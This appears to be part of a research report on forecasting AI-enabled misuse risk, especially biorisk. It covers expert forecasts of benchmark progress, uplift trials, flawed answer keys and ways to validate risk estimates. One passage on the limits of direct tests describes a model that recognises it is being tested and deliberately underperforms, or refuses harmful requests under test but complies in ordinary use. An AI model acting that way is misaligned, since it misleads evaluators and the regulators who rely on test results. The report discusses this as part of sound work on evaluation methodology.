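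Reaching the virology score was one of 13 possible capabilities in the survey. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, explain that they tested for it because the experts thought it would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. They had five teams of virologists take the test and compared the models' scores with the best team's.

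AI systems reached the threshold within months of the survey, more than five years earlier than the median forecast. This error is worrying for a regulator because a panel that expects a capability after 2030 gives little reason to test for it in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI systems had probably also reached a further threshold, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats, although most experts had expected the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040.

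Experts estimated a yearly risk of 1.5% on a condition that has since been met. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed another panel after the virology result was public, its median estimate was still 0.3%. The two panels had different members, and the later question also counted outbreaks that did great economic damage. Even so, if experts generally believed that this score made an epidemic five times as likely, the later estimate should have been higher.

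There are at least two possible reasons. Some members of the later panel may not have known about the result, and others may have reasoned differently once a system had reached the threshold. An expert who thinks a score is unlikely before 2030 may assume that if a system reaches it sooner, AI will be much more powerful in every respect. When a system does reach it and the world looks much the same, the expert may decide the test was easier than they had thought and not change their risk estimate. An organiser who stores conditional estimates for later use, as SaferAI's method does, should therefore ask some of the experts again once a system reaches the score.

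The two panels gave more similar estimates for a condition closer to real misuse. The earlier panel put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and at 0.4% if developers and DNA suppliers also adopted certain safeguards. The later panel put the risk at 1.3% if half of novices with models succeeded in the laboratory tasks. The conditions aren't identical, but the similarity suggests that experts' risk estimates are more consistent when they are based on what people can do in a laboratory than when they are based on a benchmark score.

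### Earlier benchmark forecasts

Experts underestimated benchmark progress for years. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to the actual AI outcomes.

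| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One outcome with a 10% chance would not be very surprising, but all four occurred. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and one in 500 for the experts, but this treats the outcomes as independent. They aren't, because a general speed-up in AI would raise all the scores together. The table is therefore better evidence of one large mistake about the pace of AI than of four separate mistakes.

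On this subject, experts did better than superforecasters, unlike in the Active Site trial. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were nearly equally accurate. The typical member of each group didn't beat either of two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

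This comparison slightly overstates how well the simple rules perform, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a rule that predicts nothing unusual does well on both. It also covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show how well the trend would have predicted the four AI results. But continuing a trend takes minutes, so an organiser who asks a panel to forecast a score should at least compute the trend first and ask the experts to justify any departure from it.

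The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, compared with an actual 0.01 million. They also expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did.

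*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes similar results for AI in a contest from 2021 to 2023, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of scores on benchmarks such as MATH. AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and superforecasters on one platform were the furthest off. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress. This fits the idea that quick feedback improves judgement when people understand what caused their mistakes.

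### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts don't all err in the same direction. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best scores AI systems would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
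| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. The largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark that SaferAI uses to estimate the risk of cyberattacks. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters ignored the trend, while others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

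These forecasters differed from a typical expert panel. Most had five years of experience in AI or less, and they had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected that milestone later were at least as accurate as the rest, so the group probably didn't do well just because it was made up of enthusiasts forecasting in a year of fast progress.

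The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys a more conventional group every month, including superforecasters and leading AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes how the panel's early forecasts turned out. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most members predicted a lower score, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 23% by the end of 2026. This was also well above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

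Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought of scores in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can soon start rising quickly.

AI progress was still outpacing the panel's forecasts in 2026, although its members had seen these results. In a survey that began on April 20, they predicted how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The starting point was an hour and a half, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters.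 On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. By October, Todd thought AI was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year.

Forecasts about famous mathematical problems were even further off. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters still hadn't expected this until 2035.

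### Experienced programmers with AI

The best-known forecasting error in the other direction comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI tools on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, splitting the work into smaller pieces or producing more code couldn't make AI appear to save time.

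*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) compared predictions of how AI would change the time developers needed for their tasks with the measured change. Economists expected AI to shorten the tasks by 39%, machine learning experts by 38% and the developers themselves by 24%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

Becker and colleagues gave the experts a detailed description of the study and offered up to $50 for an accurate answer, although the payment fell slowly enough as the error grew that someone who predicted a 38% saving would still have earned about $20. The experts may have relied too much on earlier experiments, which had reported savings of 21% and 56%. Their predictions lie about halfway between these figures. But those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a simple web server, which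 resemble the examples that language models train on. METR's developers were working on large, mature projects that they knew well and that had strict standards for new code.

Using the tools didn't correct the developers' mistake. After the study, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. This matters for Anthropic's staff surveys because it shows that people can work with a model for weeks and still misjudge whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

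Becker and colleagues don't claim that their result holds for other developers or later tools, and METR has since done a follow-up. The original result is still a fair test of the experts, because they were predicting this experiment with these tools.

### Is there a pattern?

Together, these studies suggest that experts underestimate how fast benchmark scores rise and overestimate how much AI helps the people who use it. If this pattern held generally, an organiser could correct for it. The pattern has reasonable explanations, but also several exceptions.

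One explanation is that experts treat a benchmark score as a measure of how much a model will help people. Virologists wrote the precise questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, but a novice may not know what to ask a model or notice when its answer is wrong. In the Active Site trial, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People who used the models more weren't more likely to succeed at growing cells. The developers, by contrast, were already so good at the work that AI had less to add. A forecaster who starts from the model's score could overlook both the novices' difficulty in using the model and the developers' existing skill.

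This explanation doesn't account for forecasts that were too high for novices without AI. The median forecast for this group was within sampling error of the measured result, but the virologists' forecast of 30% was not. The virologists may have forecast too high because success required completing all three tasks, and people often overestimate the chance that several things will all go right. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* cites research by Della Vigna and Vivalt, which found that forecasters overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. Experts may therefore overestimate the effect of any intervention, whether or not it involves AI.

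Benchmark forecasts also differ from user trials in that they predict the best score among many models, while trials measure the average result of ordinary users. If ten new models have scores that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best will typically score about 65%. A forecaster who correctly predicts the average but gives it as the forecast for the best score will be about 15 points too low.

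The timing of the results also exaggerates the pattern. If experts predict that AI will reach a capability in 2031, they can be shown to be too pessimistic as soon as AI reaches it, but they can't be shown to be too optimistic until 2031. Forecasts that can be checked early are therefore disproportionately ones that AI has beaten. This affects the forecasts for the virology threshold and the mathematical problems, but not those for a fixed date that has passed, such as the AI Digest's, which were the most accurate.

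Experts overestimated what people gained from AI in the two trials, but in other forecasts they underestimated how much people would use it. Todd reports that most members of the expert panel expected people to use AI for 4% of their work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. The AI Digest's forecasters expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by then, but it was $30.4 billion. These errors are compatible, because people will keep using AI and paying for it if they think it saves them time, as METR's developers did even when it was slowing them down.

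In the AI Digest's survey, the median forecaster also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and other weapons risks from medium to high in 2025, and the company did. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. This seems to contradict the Active Site trial, but the survey question was about OpenAI's classification of its own models, while the trial measured what novices achieved with mid-2025 models. A company may reasonably raise a rating before anyone has shown that novices succeed.

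The evidence that experts overestimate how much AI models help users comes from only two trials. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, both would be too high a quarter of the time. Both trials used models from 2025 and involved difficult work in which early errors have serious consequences. Models may help much more on easier or purely digital tasks, as they did in the computer-based biology study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues. Nobody appears to have collected forecasts for that study, so it is unknown whether experts would have overestimated the help there too.

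There are more studies of benchmark forecasts, but they overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute ran three of the surveys, and the same few years of unexpectedly fast progress explain most of the misses. If progress slowed, the same forecasting habits could produce estimates that are too high.

This is too little evidence to justify multiplying every panel's estimates by a fixed correction, and a correction for one kind of question could make estimates for another kind worse. Halving all estimates because of the Active Site trial, for example, would have further lowered benchmark forecasts that were already too low. The evidence matters most for hybrid models such as SaferAI's. Evaluators measure the benchmark score in these models, so experts' tendency to underestimate it does no harm. But experts still have to judge how much a system with that score would help an attacker, and the two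 trials suggest that they may overestimate this. If they overestimate several factors in the same model, the errors will multiply.

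## How far direct tests can be trusted

Scoring a panel's forecast against a test result treats the result as the truth. That is fair if the panel was trying to predict that result. But a regulator usually wants to know something the test measures only indirectly, such as how much a system would help an attacker. Suppose AI access raises success at a dangerous task by 10 percentage points. If a panel estimates 12 points and a trial on an easier task finds 40, the panel looks badly wrong even though its estimate was much closer to the true effect.

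### Two studies of novices

Two studies of novices probably reached different results mostly because they used different tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, while Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant gain.

The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. The laboratory trial's main result, expressed as an odds ratio, is about 0.78, with an approximate interval from 0.2 to 3.0. If both studies were measuring the same effect, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The difference is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*,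 so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Written questions and coding tasks | Hands-on laboratory work |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025, with safeguards | Leading models of mid-2025, without safety filters |
| Time | At most 1.5 to 13 hours per task | 39 sessions of four hours |
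| Participants | 10 people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with technical backgrounds | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological fields |

Differences in model access can't account for the smaller gain in the laboratory. Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and those in the laboratory had fewer restrictions.

Time may explain some of the difference, because eight weeks also gives people without AI time to watch videos, fail and try again. The participants differed too. Most of the question sets in the computer-based study depend on the same ten people, each of whom answered many questions. Some participants already had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than most novices would.

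The multiple-choice and laboratory tests differed most in their tasks. A multiple-choice question gives a novice the problem and a list of possible answers. In the laboratory, participants had to notice the problem themselves, pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and do the work by hand. Good advice on one step helped little if they failed at the next.

Task choice also mattered within the computer-based study. On a long virology task, the one closest in subject to the laboratory trial, novices with models scored 53% and novices without them scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had less to add because the organisers gave everyone the key scientific paper. If so, providing that one document was enough to remove the whole gain. The evidence is thin, because only 15 people did the task, the organisers accidentally left out part of the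 instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

The two studies don't conflict, because one measured help with answering questions and the other help with doing the work. The trial is the better guide for a regulator worried about untrained people in a laboratory. The question-based result may apply better to people who already have laboratory skills but lack specialist knowledge. Even the trial simplified the task, since participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain their own materials.

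### Weak use of the system

Novices in the computer-based study often did worse than the models they were using. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model alone scored 60.5%, while novices with models scored 42.2%. On a set of questions about molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices with models scored 25.3%.

About 83% of participants with access to models tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models. Even when they said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

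The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on such open-ended questions. But some participants had found questions from this set online, and the organisers stopped collecting data on it early, so part of the novices' advantage may have come from what they found.

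A test result is best read as a lower bound on capability. A system that solves a task can do it, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been given a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts. Technical limits can also cause failures. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI systems 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, once with internet access and once without. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one problem with internet access because it repeatedly reached its output limit, but it solved the same problem without internet access.

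A success sets a lower bound on a system's capability only if it was genuine. The system may have guessed the answer or seen it during training. Even a genuine success does not set a lower bound on uplift.

This is awkward for safety decisions, because a developer who wants to release a model usually needs an upper bound on its capabilities to show that it can't do something dangerous. A model's failure on a test supports that conclusion only if the evaluators tried about as hard as a determined attacker would, and experts have to judge how hard an attacker would try.

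A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. If it deliberately does worse, its score is still a lower bound on its ability, but its real ability could be far higher. Tests of behaviour don't provide even a lower bound, because a model that refuses harmful requests in an obvious test might comply with them in ordinary use. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic and see whether the results change, but they can't be sure they have removed every sign of a test. Asking experts doesn't avoid the problem if they base their estimates on the same tests.

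### People who won't work without AI

An uplift trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and they are becoming harder to find. METR (2026) had this problem when it followed up its early 2025 trial of open-source developers, in which tasks took longer with AI. The new study began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. As before, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task.

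This time, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks from the study for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

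Random assignment makes for a fair comparison among the tasks that developers submit, but it can't bring back the ones they withhold. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds 40 of the tasks where AI helps, the study covers 60 tasks, and AI shortens only ten of them. The measured saving is

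(10 × 5 hours) / (60 × 10 hours) ≈ 8%

A larger study with the same flaw would give the same wrong answer with a narrower interval.

METR concludes that its figures probably understate how much AI helped, but it can't say by how much. The uncertainty comes partly from developers' reluctance to give up AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

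Trials of misuse potential could develop the same problem, because they also need a group without AI. The bias could instead be in the opposite direction if people get out of practice at working without AI. The comparison group would then do worse than such groups once did, and the uplift would look larger.

METR is considering shorter studies with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It is also considering assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks but make recruitment even harder. METR also plans to explore questionnaires, although the developers in its first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own work. Evaluators who can't run a sound test may therefore end up asking people for their estimates.

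### Scores near the maximum

Some benchmarks leave almost no room to measure further progress. In Chandra and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems when it had internet access. With 50 problems, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 89% to almost 100%.

Each system also attempted the problems only once under each condition, so chance affected the scores. GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without internet access but only 21 with it, after a sign error early in a set of linked problems carried through the rest.

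High scores on single attempts can hide large differences in reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

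Weaker models differed much more from the best. Kelly and colleagues highlight 12 models that all scored at least 98.5% on a measure that gives credit for at least one success in several tries. On the measure that required consistent success, the same models scored between 18.6% and 92.4%. An evaluator who used only the first measure would have rated them almost equal.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already answered incorrectly, so these figures don't measure how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the result may be a poor guide to text-only tasks.

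Which measure matters for misuse depends on whether the user can recognise a failure and try again. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, failures are obvious and each attempt is independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. But suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gives correct advice on 97% of them, and the user can't spot the mistakes. The chance that all the advice is right is then only

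0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

Someone writing malicious code can often run it and see at once whether it works, while a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that something went wrong and still not know which step caused it. Experts in SaferAI's pilot were right to ask whether the model could solve a puzzle reliably or only once.

### Wrong answer keys

Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. They then asked the physicists who had supplied those problems, and the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions showed that the model had been right in every case.

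Such errors are common in physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six of these benchmarks and sort 308 errors by cause.

| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 31% |
| Model was wrong | 19 | 6% |

In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for a formula that was the same as the reference answer but written differently.

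After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Almost all of the rise came from removing 86 faulty questions out of 202. The model's average number of accepted answers fell only slightly, from about 96 to about 91. A forecast of 80% would have looked far too optimistic before the audit and almost exactly right afterwards.

The results for CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, are even further apart. GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official solutions, so their experts worked out their own and gave the model 82.6% on 56 of the problems, before changing any of the questions. The 14 missing problems can't explain the gap, because the model got about 23 correct answers on average across all 70 problems in the published evaluation, but about 46 across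 only 56 in the new one.

The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because both teams mainly looked for correct answers that had been marked wrong. Chandra and colleagues rechecked answers they had marked wrong. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues audited only questions on which graders had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. Neither check would have found a wrong answer that matched a wrong key. Some of the physicists in Chandra and colleagues' study had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a model's answer and the key could in principle contain the same mistake.

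Biology benchmarks have similar faults. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the company FutureHouse found about 29% of the answers in those subjects to be incorrect or misleading. The benchmark's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. The benchmark's creators later estimated the error rate at 18%.

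Errors in the answer key matter most when a developer uses a score as a danger threshold. If 18% to 29% of the listed answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score only 71% to 82%. Such a system could not cross a threshold of 85%, however dangerous it was.

Comparisons between two groups are less sensitive to wrong answer keys. Suppose people with AI would score 40% and people without it 10%, but a fifth of the answer keys are wrong and nobody's answers match them. The scores fall to 32% and 8%, but the ratio is still 4. This is somewhat reassuring about the computer-based novice study, in which only 18 of the 210 tasks came from Humanity's Last Exam.

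### Expert judgement inside tests

Direct tests also depend on experts, who choose the tasks, write the answers, decide which alternative answers deserve credit and set the standard for success. In the physics audits, different experts' decisions about answer keys and grading changed the scores far more than most model improvements would.

Even when the result is a physical measurement, someone has to decide what counts as success. On the second day of Active Site's trial, the organisers added an easier standard for the introductory skill, because few participants were meeting the original one and they needed to pass to continue. After the trial, the organisers cut the required yield of harmless virus to a fifth of the original. They made this change before they knew who had used a model, so they couldn't have favoured either group. But only nine people completed the core tasks, and a different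 threshold might have changed that number noticeably.

Even with these choices, a test differs from an expert panel because it breaks the expert's work into small decisions that other people can check. The physicists found their mistakes because a model gave a different answer and they could recheck the calculation. Someone who estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic has no such calculation to recheck.

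But agreement between a panel and a test is weaker evidence if the same people wrote the test and sat on the panel. If virologists wrongly believe that a certain skill is the main obstacle for novices, they may write a benchmark about that skill and then, on a panel, treat a high score as a sign of great danger. The test would seem to support their view, but both rest on the same assumption. Organisers can reduce this risk by choosing panel members who had no part in designing the test.

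### How quickly results age

Active Site's trial began on June 26, 2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended, so they did most of their work with older models. The results came out on February 18, 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began. A new model also became available halfway through Zhang and colleagues' study, but only 11% of participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results.

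METR's two studies suggest how much results can change. In the first, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, the ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, but that figure has all the problems described above, and those ten may not be typical of the original group. By early 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier.

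A finding that a system gives novices substantial help remains relevant for as long as people can use that system or a better one without stronger safeguards, but a finding of no significant help can become obsolete within months if a better model is released. Results for people without AI change more slowly, so an evaluator could save time and money by testing a new group with current models and comparing it with an earlier group that had only the internet. Without random assignment, however, the two groups might differ in ways that bias the comparison.

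A cheaper option is to check whether newer models give better advice on the same tasks, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. This can show that an old result is out of date, but someone still has to estimate how many more novices would now succeed. A developer who cites last year's trial as evidence that this year's model is safe has in effect estimated that novices' success rate hasn't changed much, and should have to defend that estimate like any other forecast.

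## How estimates and tests could be validated

The obvious way to check a risk estimate is to wait and see what happens, but for rare disasters this takes far too long. Suppose one panel puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The first figure implies a 97.0% chance of ten years without an epidemic (0.997¹⁰), and the second implies an 86.0% chance (0.985¹⁰). Ten quiet years therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only

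0.970 / 0.860 ≈ 1.13

Someone who initially thought the two panels equally likely to be right would now give the first a 53% chance. It would take about 190 quiet years for the evidence to favour the lower figure by a factor of ten, and the AI systems the panels had in mind would be out of use long before then.

An epidemic would be stronger evidence, favouring the higher figure by a factor of five, enough to cancel out about 130 years without one. But regulators want the estimate so that they can prevent an epidemic, and if one happened, investigators might never find out whether AI had contributed to it.

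An organiser can get evidence sooner by asking about many rare events at once. If experts give a 0.3% chance to each of 190 unrelated events in the coming year, they should expect about 0.6 to happen. If the true chances are 1.5%, about three should. This tests whether the experts' small probabilities are too small in general, but most of the events would have nothing to do with AI.

### Questions with early answers

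Calibration questions are the usual way to check expert estimates, and the best ones for AI misuse depend on what the panel is estimating. Experts who judge what a system can do could predict benchmark scores that evaluators have measured but not published, and experts who judge uplift could predict the results of unfinished trials. A panel estimating how many people would attempt an attack would need something like unpublished figures on foiled plots, if a security agency were willing to share them.

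Good calibration questions are scarce, and a few aren't enough to identify overconfident experts reliably. With five questions, Cooke's severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, has a 36% chance of scoring below the usual threshold for statistical accuracy. With ten, the chance is 54%. Asking about each task in a single trial would provide more questions, but an expert's errors on them may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, 12 such questions provide about as much evidence as two unrelated ones. Several small trials by different teams would be more useful.

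The panel should register its forecasts before anyone knows the results. Otherwise an organiser can publish the forecasts that did well and leave out the rest. If ten panels each have a 20% chance of landing close to the result by luck, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. The registered record should include the exact definition of success, the rule for combining the estimates, and what happens if the definition changes, as Active Site's did.

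### Checks that need no outcome

Some mistakes are visible without any outcome. An epidemic can't be more likely by 2030 than by 2050, for example. An organiser can also compare an expert's present estimate with what the expert expects to believe after a test. Suppose an expert puts the yearly risk at 0.3%, and would raise it to 0.7% if a trial found large uplift and lower it to 0.2% if it didn't. These answers fit together only if the expert thinks large uplift has a 20% chance:

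0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.3%

If the expert thinks large uplift is as likely as not, their present estimate should be 0.45%. The organiser can point this out and let the expert decide which answer to change. It is best to check each expert's answers separately, because a group's medians may be inconsistent even when every member's answers are consistent.

Answers to conditional questions can seem incoherent because of how the questions are worded. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster might expect governments to introduce mandates when deaths are high, and so predict more deaths with a mandate while believing that mandates save lives. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking about a change that happens immediately while everything else stays the same. The question about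 AI matching the best virologists may have had a similar problem.

A reliable estimate should also respond to relevant evidence. An organiser could randomly choose half the panel to read a new test report before giving their first estimates, then compare the two halves. If the report shows that a system gives novices much more help than expected and the estimates don't differ, the experts may be repeating an opinion they already held. The organiser could also try a report on an irrelevant ability, which shouldn't change the estimates. Varying the order of the questions between experts would show whether the order affects their answers.

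Passing these checks doesn't prove that an estimate is right. Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on checkable questions and sensitivity to evidence as necessary for reliability, so an estimator that fails either is unreliable. Coherence is also necessary but not sufficient. If the expert in the example divided all three risk estimates by ten, the results would fit together just as well.

### Asking a second panel

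Another check is to put the same question to two panels that don't communicate. The further apart their answers are, the larger the error at least one panel must have made. If one panel says 0.3% and the other says 3%, at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than three. Agreement doesn't show that the error is small, because both panels could be wrong by the same amount.

Reciprocal scoring rewards effort on questions that nobody will be able to answer for decades, if ever. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups, asks each person to predict the other group's median answer, and pays them more the closer they get. Forecasters who believe the other group is careful and well informed should expect its answer to be close to the truth, so their best strategy is to work out the truth as well as they can.

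Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly offered some participants prizes for being close to the results, and others prizes for being close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, which is reciprocal scoring. They told the rest that accuracy wouldn't count. The median error scores were −0.53 for those rewarded on results, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the group with no reward, where lower is better and zero is the unrewarded group's average error. When the researchers scored the forecasters' whole ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring but still better than no reward.

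This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But participants could look up recent figures for most of these quantities and expect the other panel to do the same. For the yearly risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, there are only published estimates, such as the median of 0.3% from two earlier panels. A forecaster who wants to match another group could simply give that number.

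Karger and colleagues recognise this danger. They imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same answer about deaths from future pandemics. All three could do serious modelling and answer 500 million, do a quick search and answer 100 million, or do no work and answer zero. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one forecaster will always do the work and expects careful work to lead everyone to the same number.

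Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to leave out what only they know. An expert who has seen an unpublished report might ignore it because they doubt that the other group has seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, compared with 28% for a team of 12. Large teams help less if the information is secret, as it often is in biosecurity, because perhaps nobody else can find it.

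Forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters how 13 policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2020 without a new policy was 280,000, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September.

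The policy ranking might still be right, because an error in the total can cancel out when policies are compared. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low place given to banning gatherings of more than 50 people. Support was weaker for the forecasters' top single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, although the studies defined such orders differently. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with reciprocal scoring. That seems right for AI misuse too. An organiser could use trial results to choose forecasters, and reciprocal scoring to motivate them on questions without known answers.

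### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

Choosing forecasters by their record assumes that someone who accurately predicts the results of next year's trial will also estimate the risk of a catastrophe well. Some evidence on this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

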